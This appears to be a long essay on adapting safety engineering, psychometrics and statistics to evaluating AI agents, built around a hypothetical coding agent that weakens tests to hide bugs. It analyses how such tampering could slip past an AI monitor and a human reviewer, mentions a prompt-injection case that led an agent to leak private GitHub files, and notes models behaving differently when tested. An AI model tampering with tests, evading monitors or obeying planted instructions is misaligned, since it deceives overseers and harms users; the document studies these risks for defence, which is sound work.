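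Ontario's study also compared hospitals with their own past, so the lack of a control group can't fully explain why the results differed. Selective publication probably contributes. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. If each had written up its own experience, the six would have had a better chance of publication. Ontario also had less room to improve, because its initial death rate was less than half that of the eight hospitals. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* (Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2016) found fewer deaths after a Chilean hospital adopted the checklist, and likewise suggests that the gain depends on how good care was to begin with.

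### Ticking the boxes

Perhaps Ontario's staff filled in the checklist without using it as intended. The hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes the doubts of the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell among the patients in those operations but not among the rest. Urbach and colleagues warn that this comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams are more likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger.

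Ontario didn't require team training either, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Most of the other studies with large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists. But training does not guarantee a benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after, though infections following bowel surgery fell by half.

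### Authority, and the Michigan programme

Hospitals may also have adopted the WHO checklist without the accountability and incident reporting that made checklists work in aviation. An airline captain who ignores a checklist has to answer to an employer and a regulator. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report incidents confidentially to a system run by NASA.

A programme in Michigan intensive care units aimed to prevent infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart. Staff had to follow five practices, including washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine and removing tubes that the patient no longer needed. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported that infections in 103 units fell from an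 average of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months. The study had no control group, but later research with controls, including a randomised trial of the programme elsewhere, suggests that the effect was probably real.

Popular accounts credited Michigan's results to a simple checklist. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that such accounts invite "cargo cult quality improvement", in which people copy a programme's outward form and expect the same results. In Michigan, a nurse watched each catheter insertion and had the authority to stop the doctor. If the doctor carried on, the nurse could phone the programme's leaders. No nurse ever did, but some nurses found the threat very effective, and a few doctors phoned to complain that the programme was stirring up revolution among the nurses. When a unit failed to send in its infection figures, the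 leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive.

This is an informed reconstruction, not a test. Two of the five authors had led the programme, and nobody studied the units at work while it was running.

### The English copy

Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat the success in more than 200 intensive care units with a programme called Matching Michigan. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues compared the two programmes in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013). They spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were taking part.

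| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Leadership | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Contact between units | Workshops every six months and frequent group calls | Two training events; calls stopped because few people joined |
| Novelty of the practices | New as a checklist to the units taking part | Government policy since 2007 |
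| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff independent of the unit | Each unit decided |

England's final infection rate matched Michigan's. But the English units had joined the programme in four groups at different times, so the later groups showed what was happening without it. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as fast. Most of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look responsible for all of it, which is good reason to be wary of impressive results from other studies of that kind.

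The observers saw little of the authority or sense of community found in Michigan. Only two of the 17 participating units consistently used a checklist when inserting lines. One junior doctor described inserting them with only gloves for protection because a senior doctor did it that way and would not allow anything else. Many staff regarded the programme as one more government demand to fix a problem they had already solved, and in one unit somebody crossed out the title on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

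Yet infections were low, so hospitals can evidently prevent them without Michigan's particular culture, as long as staff follow the five practices reliably. Staff in many English units already did, partly because of years of government pressure that they resented. Authority mattered more where earlier efforts had failed. Staff in one unit credited the programme with transforming their work. The unit's senior doctors had asked experienced nurses to watch them insert lines and to interrupt if they made a mistake, so that junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. Staff in five other units said that the programme had boosted existing efforts, and 11 units changed little.

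### Borrowing a method for AI evaluation

The team testing the coding agent could copy the surgeons' pause by having someone read out the model version, the agent's permissions and the definition of tampering before each batch of runs. Someone who has run such tests before should help write the list, because a surgeon or a pilot would not think to ask whether the agent can see the hidden tests. Michigan's organisers met the same need for local knowledge by setting the five practices for every unit and letting each unit write its own checklist around them.

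Customising a checklist is unlikely to be enough. Nine Ontario hospitals did this, and their results were not noticeably better, though nine is a small sample. Teams adapting a method must also decide who can act on what it reveals. If a junior engineer notices during the pause before a run that the team has loaded last month's version of the agent, the engineer must be able to stop the run, even when the department has a deadline.

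The team then needs to find out whether the pause prevents mistakes. A record that people completed it before every batch would be no more informative than Ontario's 98%. A better measure is the share of test runs later found to have had the wrong model, permissions or scoring rule. Someone outside the team should count these runs, since some English units with high infection rates dismissed the figures as bad data. A company with several evaluation teams could introduce the pause in stages, as England did with its four groups of intensive care units. It could then use the teams still waiting to estimate how much the error rate would have fallen without the pause.

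## Working out what could go wrong: what safety engineers and subject specialists bring

An evaluation team won't test for a harm that nobody imagined. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method of finding hazards.

Safety engineers have used such methods for decades. They developed them for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, where many parts fail at known rates and a design may stay the same for years. AI systems have neither known failure rates for their parts nor such stable designs, so an evaluation team needs to work out which methods are suitable before adopting them.

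### Working up from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of a system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual steps. An analyst lists what each part should do and how it could fail. Each failure then gets three scores from 1 to 10, for the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it. Multiplying the scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

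The repository that the coding agent will work on includes an automated test suite, which should reject changes that break the product. The suite has failed if it accepts a broken change. An analyst might score this failure 8 for severity, because customers would receive the faulty code, 4 for likelihood, because agents sometimes weaken tests, and 7 for difficulty of detection. The risk priority number is then 8 × 4 × 7 = 224.

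The number helps a team decide where to start, but it doesn't measure risk. Scores of 10, 2 and 3 multiply to 60, and so do scores of 3, 4 and 5, although the first failure may be a catastrophe and the second a nuisance. The detection score should also be highest for the failures that are hardest to detect. Rismani and colleagues give the highest score to those most likely to be detected, which would give higher priority to failures that are easier to catch.

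### Working down from the accident

A fault tree starts with one event that the engineers want to prevent. The analyst asks what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on. An "or" joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" joins them when all must happen together.

For the coding agent, the event at the top might be a weakened test entering the main codebase. That requires the agent to weaken a test, *and* an AI monitor to miss it, *and* the human reviewer to miss it. The reviewer could miss it by approving the change unread *or* by reading it and not seeing the problem.

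Engineers who know how often the events at the bottom happen can calculate the chance of the one at the top. Where an "and" joins two failures, they usually multiply the rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If the monitor and the reviewer each miss 10% of weakened tests, multiplying gives 1%, so 10 out of 1,000 would get past both. But if 100 of the 1,000 are well disguised and both safeguards struggle with those, the failures are not independent, and more than 10 are likely to get past both.

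| Kind of weakened test | Number | Missed by the monitor | Missed by the reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 900 | 20 | 20 | Fewer than 1 |
| Well disguised | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | About 64 |

Each safeguard still misses 10%, yet together they let through more than six times as many changes as the multiplication predicted. That figure still assumes the two make independent mistakes within each row. If they always missed the same changes, all 100 would get through.

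There are good reasons to expect such overlap in AI systems. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may accept the same bad justifications, and a reviewer who has seen the monitor's verdict may read less carefully. The team can measure the overlap by showing both safeguards the same changes and counting how many get past both. Testing each safeguard separately would give an accurate figure of 10% for each but would not reveal the overlap.

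A fault can also disable the safeguard against it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's system for clearing smoke from the cabin.

### Looking for unsafe commands

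Some accidents happen even though every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the boats' motion set off the devices. Customers could not drive off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find problems of this kind because it looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. It calls these commands control actions, and they can come from a person, a team or a computer program. The analysis has four steps:

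1. Name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, which maps who or what can direct each part of the system and what feedback they get.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
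4. Work out why someone might take each unsafe control action, and why a safe one might have no effect.

For the coding agent, the losses might include harm to customers from a faulty product, a leak of company secrets, and the company losing control of its own code. One hazard behind the first loss is that the main codebase contains changes that no valid test has checked. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint, that every change must pass a valid test before it enters the codebase. A simple control structure looks like this:

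| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering manager | Sets the review rules and the agent's permissions | Reports of incidents and delays |
| Reviewer | Approves or rejects changes | Test results, the agent's summary, the changed code |
| Coding agent | Edits code and tests, submits changes | Test results and error messages |

Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. Here the agent can edit the tests that provide feedback on its work, and the reviewer relies on the same tests.

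The control action here is the reviewer's approval. Withholding it could be dangerous if an urgent security fix is waiting. Approving a change before its tests have finished would be a timing error. Duration doesn't matter for a single approval, but it would for a standing permission to submit changes without review. The most worrying case is that *the reviewer approves a change that weakens the test meant to check it*.

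A conscientious reviewer might wrongly approve a change for ordinary reasons. The screen shows that all tests have passed, and the agent's summary describes the bug as fixed. To save space, the screen hides changes to test files unless the reviewer clicks on them. With thirty more changes waiting, the reviewer concludes that the bug is gone and approves this one. The test suite ran properly, the screen worked as designed and the reviewer followed the procedure, so an FMEA that examined each part separately could easily overlook the problem.

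This scenario leads to two requirements: the screen must highlight any change to an existing test, and the original tests must also run on the new code. It also suggests a trial in which the team mixes 40 changes with weakened tests into 400 ordinary ones in a copy of the repository, gives half the reviewers the old screen and half the new one, and counts how many of the 40 each group approves. The reviewers would know that the team had planted some bad changes, but not which ones. From the trial of the agent alone, the company might learn that the agent tampers in 6 runs out of 300, but not how many of those six would have reached customers.

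Existing tests of coding agents can supply more cases. Each task in *V³AST-Bench* (2026) specifies the context that makes an action prohibited, such as what the agent is authorized to do, much as STPA requires for an unsafe control action. *SABER* (2026) includes harm that occurs without an attacker, such as an agent resetting a whole database when a small change would have been enough.

### What still works on an AI system

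Safety engineers can check every control action in the same four ways whatever the controller is made of. This habit resembles the general rules of experimental design that carried over between fields of psychology. Safety engineers are also used to treating the tired reviewer as part of the system, and to keeping a record that links each test to a requirement, a hazard and a loss. Anyone who later asks why the trial needs 40 planted changes, or whether a new review screen makes the trial unnecessary, can find the answer in that record.

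In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) used an adapted form of STPA to derive enforceable rules from the losses they wanted to prevent. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and a calendar agent moves a conflicting work meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The analysis produced a requirement to leave private information out of such emails, which they turned into a precise rule that software outside the agent could enforce. In a mathematical model of the system, an automated search found leaks without the rules and none with them. They haven't yet shown that this works on a live agent.

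They chose a calendar agent because its job is narrow. They argue that an agent that can do almost anything is hard to secure because nobody can write down precisely what it should and shouldn't do. The coding agent falls between the two. A company can forbid it to touch the payroll system but can't list every acceptable way to fix a bug.

Failure rates also don't carry over to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) compares cyberattacks with loss of control, which it defines as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop what AI systems do to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. Analysts of cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and decades of records from which to estimate probabilities. For loss of control, there is no agreed way to divide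 the route to disaster into steps and there are no past catastrophes to count, so an engineer who put a number in every box of a fault tree would have to invent them.

Engineers can still reduce risks they can't quantify. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that don't require probability estimates, such as dividing a system into compartments so that damage can't spread. For the coding agent, that could mean giving it access to one product's code instead of the whole repository.

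A language model doesn't divide neatly into parts either. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that it is hard to list a large model's functions because "the boundaries are not there anymore". An analyst can treat the whole model as one component, as the control structure above does, but then has to test it to discover its failures. Those failures may change with the next version, so although the control structure will often still apply, the team has to reconsider the scenarios and run the tests again.

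### Whether the methods find more

Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, with less effort. However, they developed the method, and the comparisons were with other formal methods. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. According to a report that Thomas co-wrote, finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging for software, but the pilot aimed to keep services running, and it is easier to see which incidents an analysis would have prevented after they have happened.

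In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners, from six companies, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed how the practitioner might use it. The practitioners liked the methods' structure, which many felt their own work lacked. They were less sure how well either method would work for a model that has no single use, and several doubted that their companies would make time for it. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".

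These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, and nobody counted how many hazards they could find. The interviews are better evidence of obstacles to adoption. Practitioners found FMEA more familiar than STPA, and some wanted proof that STPA worked before investing in it. A safety engineer joining an AI company should therefore expect to spend time persuading colleagues as well as analysing the system.

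More recent studies have carried out the analysis. Mylius, for example, applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent doing research inside the company that built it, with safeguards against the theft of company secrets. One cause of failure he identified was that security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers wanted to finish a project. Michigan's organisers had dealt with a similar problem by giving nurses the power to stop a doctor.

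Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to analyze a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They did not use FMEA or fault trees because loss of control may develop gradually, without a broken part or an obvious triggering event. With one of the related methods, which is designed to find gaps in a written plan, they found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents named somebody who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Companies may have such a person without saying so, but a team evaluating the coding agent could ask its client, and it would not have known to ask from testing the model.

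None of these studies compares the hazards a safety engineer finds with those AI staff find on their own. Mylius proposes a pilot to make this comparison. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list and record the cost. He estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks.

An evaluation team can try this on a small scale by having its AI engineers write down everything they think the coding agent could do wrong, then having a safety engineer who hasn't seen the list carry out an STPA. The useful measure is how many of the additional hazards found by the STPA the team can reproduce in a test, since a longer list isn't necessarily better. Two safety engineers working separately would be better than one. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would probably draw different control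 structures and find different hazards, so a single analyst's success or failure may be weak evidence about the method.

AI may take over some of the routine work. Mylius thinks dividing the analysis into small, recorded steps makes it easier to delegate to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and finds hazards, such as the tool sending out a report with unresolved errors. Someone who understands the method will still have to check the result.

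### What a virologist can add

A team using STPA still needs specialists who know how a dangerous virus behaves in a laboratory. To assess whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, evaluators need a threat model, which describes who might attempt it, what steps they would have to take and where they would get stuck. Subject specialists know which steps look easy on paper but are hard to carry out. A chemist can also judge whether a model's advice would solve a practical laboratory problem or only repeats a textbook.

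Specialists' knowledge is narrower than their job titles suggest. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists answering questions matched to their own specialities scored an average of only 22.1%, even with access to the internet.

The score of a fifth understates what virologists know, because a person gets a question right only by picking out all the true statements in a list and none of the false ones. Someone who knows most of the answer gets no credit. The designers also wanted questions that are hard to look up. Even so, specialists who miss most of the questions in their own areas can't each represent the whole of virology. Practical knowledge seems to be scattered among people who have carried out particular procedures, just as the taste researchers knew how to deal with the aftertaste of cola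 and other experienced psychologists did not.

An employer should therefore ask which procedures a candidate has personally carried out, and how recently, instead of advertising for "a biologist". A threat model that covers several stages may need a different specialist for each. At least two specialists should grade the same model answers separately, because a disagreement may show that the question lies outside one grader's experience. The low human score also makes a model's result easy to misread. A model that beats the experts has answered written questions better than they did, but only a trial with people in a laboratory could show whether its help makes a practical difference.

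Specialists also deserve more trust on some parts of a threat model than on others. A virologist learns within days whether a cell culture has grown, so experience should improve their judgement about why one fails. They get no such regular feedback on how many people want to cause an epidemic or how persistent those people would be. A team might consult someone who has studied actual attackers about those questions, and it should record the answer as a separate assumption so that nobody trusts it on a biologist's authority.

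Cyber specialists are in a better position because attacks are common and investigators can often reconstruct them. They would probably recognise a case that Doshi and colleagues mention, in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files on the code-hosting site GitHub and then publish the contents publicly. Reading files and publishing changes are both normal work for a coding agent, and the leak came from combining them. A security specialist contributes the known attack, and a safety engineer would then ask which other combinations are dangerous. An agent with 12 tools has 132 ordered pairs of different tools, few enough for them to review together.

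## Designing the test: what measurement specialists and statisticians bring

The hazard analysis gives the evaluation team a list of things the coding agent might do wrong, including weakening a test to hide a bug. The team must now design a trial to measure how often the agent does this. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They infer such traits from a person's answers to a limited set of questions, and psychometrics is largely the study of when those inferences are sound.

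### Does the trial measure tampering?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Suppose the team counts a run as tampering whenever the agent edits a test file. Even if the team detected every edit accurately, it would wrongly count an agent that correctly updates an outdated test, and it would miss an agent that leaves the test files alone but writes code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers.

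Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, trace many such mistakes to AI researchers often going straight from a broad idea to counting instances of it. Social scientists first define explicitly which observable events count. For the coding agent, the definition might be "any change that lets faulty code pass its tests". The engineers who will review the agent's work can debate that definition without seeing the scoring script.

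Psychometricians then look for several kinds of evidence that the test is valid:

- **Content validity:** the trial covers the important ways to tamper, such as deleting a test, loosening it or writing code that only works on the test's inputs.
- **Convergent validity:** the results agree with those of other sound tests of tampering.
- **Discriminant validity:** the results don't simply track something else, such as coding ability. A weak agent may tamper rarely because it can't find the test files.
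- **Predictive validity:** agents that tamper more in the trial also tamper more in real repositories.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule), using results from 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Results on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, agreed more closely with results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

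The benchmarks' scoring format also predicted how well they agreed better than the property they were supposed to measure did. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, since two benchmarks can use a word like "bias" for different things. But the company can learn little about tampering from a vendor's high "safety score" until someone has read the questions.

### Would it give the same answer twice?

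Reliability is the consistency of a test's results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the standard rule that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Psychologists check reliability by giving people different versions of a test. For the coding agent, the team can repeat runs, reword the instructions and have two people classify the same transcripts.

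Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the same 500 programming tasks, ten times in each of several set-ups. Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' output did not remove the variation. The models were weaker than the best models of late 2026, whose scores may vary less. Still, if a vendor runs each version once and reports a two-point improvement, the difference may be due to chance.

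An average score also doesn't show how often an agent can repeat a success. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

The best models show a smaller version of this gap even on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions, and 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86%.

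If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because failures concentrate on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, got 97.8% of single attempts right and answered 97.5% of questions correctly four times out of four, so it fails on nearly the same few questions every time. An evaluator learns little about such a model by repeating a question and much more by asking a new version of it.

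While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate reliability on everyday questions. People got 91% right, but they answered only one version from each family, once, so the 86% does not show that people are more reliable.

### From a sample of bugs to the whole codebase

The bugs in the trial are a sample of those the agent will handle in real use. If an engineer picks 30 because they are easy to reproduce, the results may not apply to bugs that are hard to reproduce, on which an agent is more likely to cheat. A survey statistician would sort last year's bugs by type and difficulty, then draw some at random from each group.

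In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers follow such principles. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly published between 2020 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

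| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% used one that other researchers would dispute, as often happens with words like "harmlessness". So only about four in ten of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues also point out that a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers.

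Some of the experts' answers involved judgement, and two people who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers academic benchmarks, and a company's private evaluations may be better or worse. Even so, the 16% suggests that someone with ordinary statistical training could improve many AI tests.

### How much 300 clean runs prove

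Suppose the agent fixes 60 of 100 bugs, and fixing one bug doesn't change its chance of fixing another. The standard error of the pass rate is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%.

A rival agent that fixes 70 out of 100 bugs may therefore be no better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent trials of each system. Giving both agents the same bugs and comparing them bug by bug can reduce that number, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains.

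A trial that finds no tampering needs a different calculation, because the formula above would give a standard error of zero. If the agent tampers with probability *p* in each run, the chance of 300 clean independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent tampers in less than 1% of such runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper limit.

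But the team would probably write 30 scenarios and run each 10 times. An agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again, so the tenth run adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure how alike the runs of a scenario are with the intra-cluster correlation, *r*. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always turn out the same. With *m* runs of each scenario, the "design effect" is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

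With 10 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs are then worth about 55, and the upper bound on tampering rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Other ways of dividing up 300 clean runs give different bounds at the same correlation:

| Scenarios × runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound on tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
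| 150 × 2 | 1.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 60 × 5 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 30 × 10 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% |

The team can't estimate the correlation from the trial if every run is clean, because then all the runs have the same result. It has to estimate the correlation from runs of an earlier agent that did tamper, or report the bound for several assumed values. In the worst case, a correlation of 1, the effective sample size is 30, the number of scenarios, and the bound is about 10%.

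Many evaluators ignore this problem. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, reports Miller's finding in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors can more than triple after correcting for related items. A statistician can make this correction without knowing anything about AI, much as general rules of experimental design carried over between fields of psychology. But deciding which scenarios are really different takes someone who knows agents, because two unrelated bugs may lead an agent to take the same shortcut.

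No realistic number of runs can rule out very rare events. To show that an agent does something disastrous less than once in 100,000 runs, a team would need about 300,000 independent runs with no disaster. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophes. Kaur works for a security vendor, but the arithmetic behind this criticism is standard. Kaur argues for methods that are better at exposing an unsafe model, instead of ever larger sets of questions.

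### What trial designers add

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no experience of such work, and spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

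In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Without the internet group for comparison, the 69% could have looked like alarming evidence of what AI lets beginners do. The coding agent's trial needs a comparison as well. An agent that weakens tests in 2% of its bug fixes looks less worrying if the company's own engineers do so in 3% of theirs.

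Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance, which stopped them from choosing whichever result looked most interesting. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed all three. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, but that analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence. The researchers also lowered the threshold for success in one task after the trial ended, but before they learned which results belonged to which group.

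The trial had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Because so few people completed them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI was useless to the novices. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

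Expert advice and pilot tests had made the tasks look easier than they were. An evaluation team needs a good estimate of how often the behaviour occurs from its own pilot, because rarer behaviour requires larger trials. Detecting a fall in the tampering rate from 2% to 1% under new instructions would take about 2,300 independent runs with each set of instructions, for the usual 80% power. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take only about 430 per set.

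AI companies released new models while the trial was still running. GPT-5 reached participants on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. By November 2026, Kelly and colleagues were testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Medical researchers can usually count on a drug staying the same until their results appear. An AI evaluator needs a trial that is cheap enough to repeat, or early measures that show whether a new model has made the old result obsolete.

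### Where human testing is a poor guide

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) objects to giving language models IQ tests and personality questionnaires. Designers calibrate these tests on a particular population, and the scores may mean nothing outside it. A test can compare two groups only if it has "measurement invariance", which means that members of either group with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give any particular answer. Evaluators can't assume that this holds between people and language models.

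On a common personality questionnaire, agreeing with some statements raises a score and agreeing with others lowers it. A model that gives the same answer to every statement can therefore score close to the human average without having anything like a human personality. A coding agent might also give perfect answers to an employer's honesty questionnaire and then edit the tests its code is supposed to pass.

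Test designers can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult either. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Psychometricians normally deal with such surprises by trying out questions on a large sample of test-takers. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many descend from the same few, so they don't amount to a sample of 4,500 independent test-takers.

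Leaked questions are a problem for exam boards and a worse one for AI evaluators, because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text. The reuse of old material that Bean and colleagues found makes this data contamination more likely. If the team takes its bugs from a public project, the agent may have seen the solutions in training. It would then fix more bugs in the test than it could at work, and might tamper less because it would rarely get stuck. Newly written bugs avoid this problem as long as they stay private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

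The system may also change between the test and its use. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right for 50% of the question families in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so for 74%. Settings also affect results. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92% to 74% when Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning it did before answering. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want verification to continue after deployment, using incident reports and evidence from real use. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

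### The case for social-science measurement

Wallach and colleagues agree that evaluators shouldn't simply give human tests to AI systems. They want evaluators to borrow the process social scientists use to build and check measures. Social scientists have used it for decades on subjects such as democracy and media bias, which are not human abilities. The process also requires them to recheck a measure's validity whenever they use it in a new context, so they are used to dealing with a change of population.

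Desai and colleagues adapted a method that psychologists published in 1959 and used it to find faults in current AI benchmarks, which supports this view. Their study doesn't show that a psychometrician would design a better trial than an AI engineer who had learned the method.

Sühr and colleagues also want to use psychometric methods, but they would build new tests around traits that matter in AI systems. They point out that AI researchers can do experiments that psychologists can't. An evaluator can restart the coding agent from the same point with one file name changed and see whether it behaves differently.

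Measurement specialists and statisticians remain sceptical about what benchmark scores mean. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. A ranking may be enough to choose between two agents, but a company deciding whether to give one agent access to its code needs to know whether the 2% tampering rate from the trial will hold in the live system. It could start the agent on a single low-risk product, have engineers check a random sample of its changes for tampering, and compare the rate they find with the trial's.

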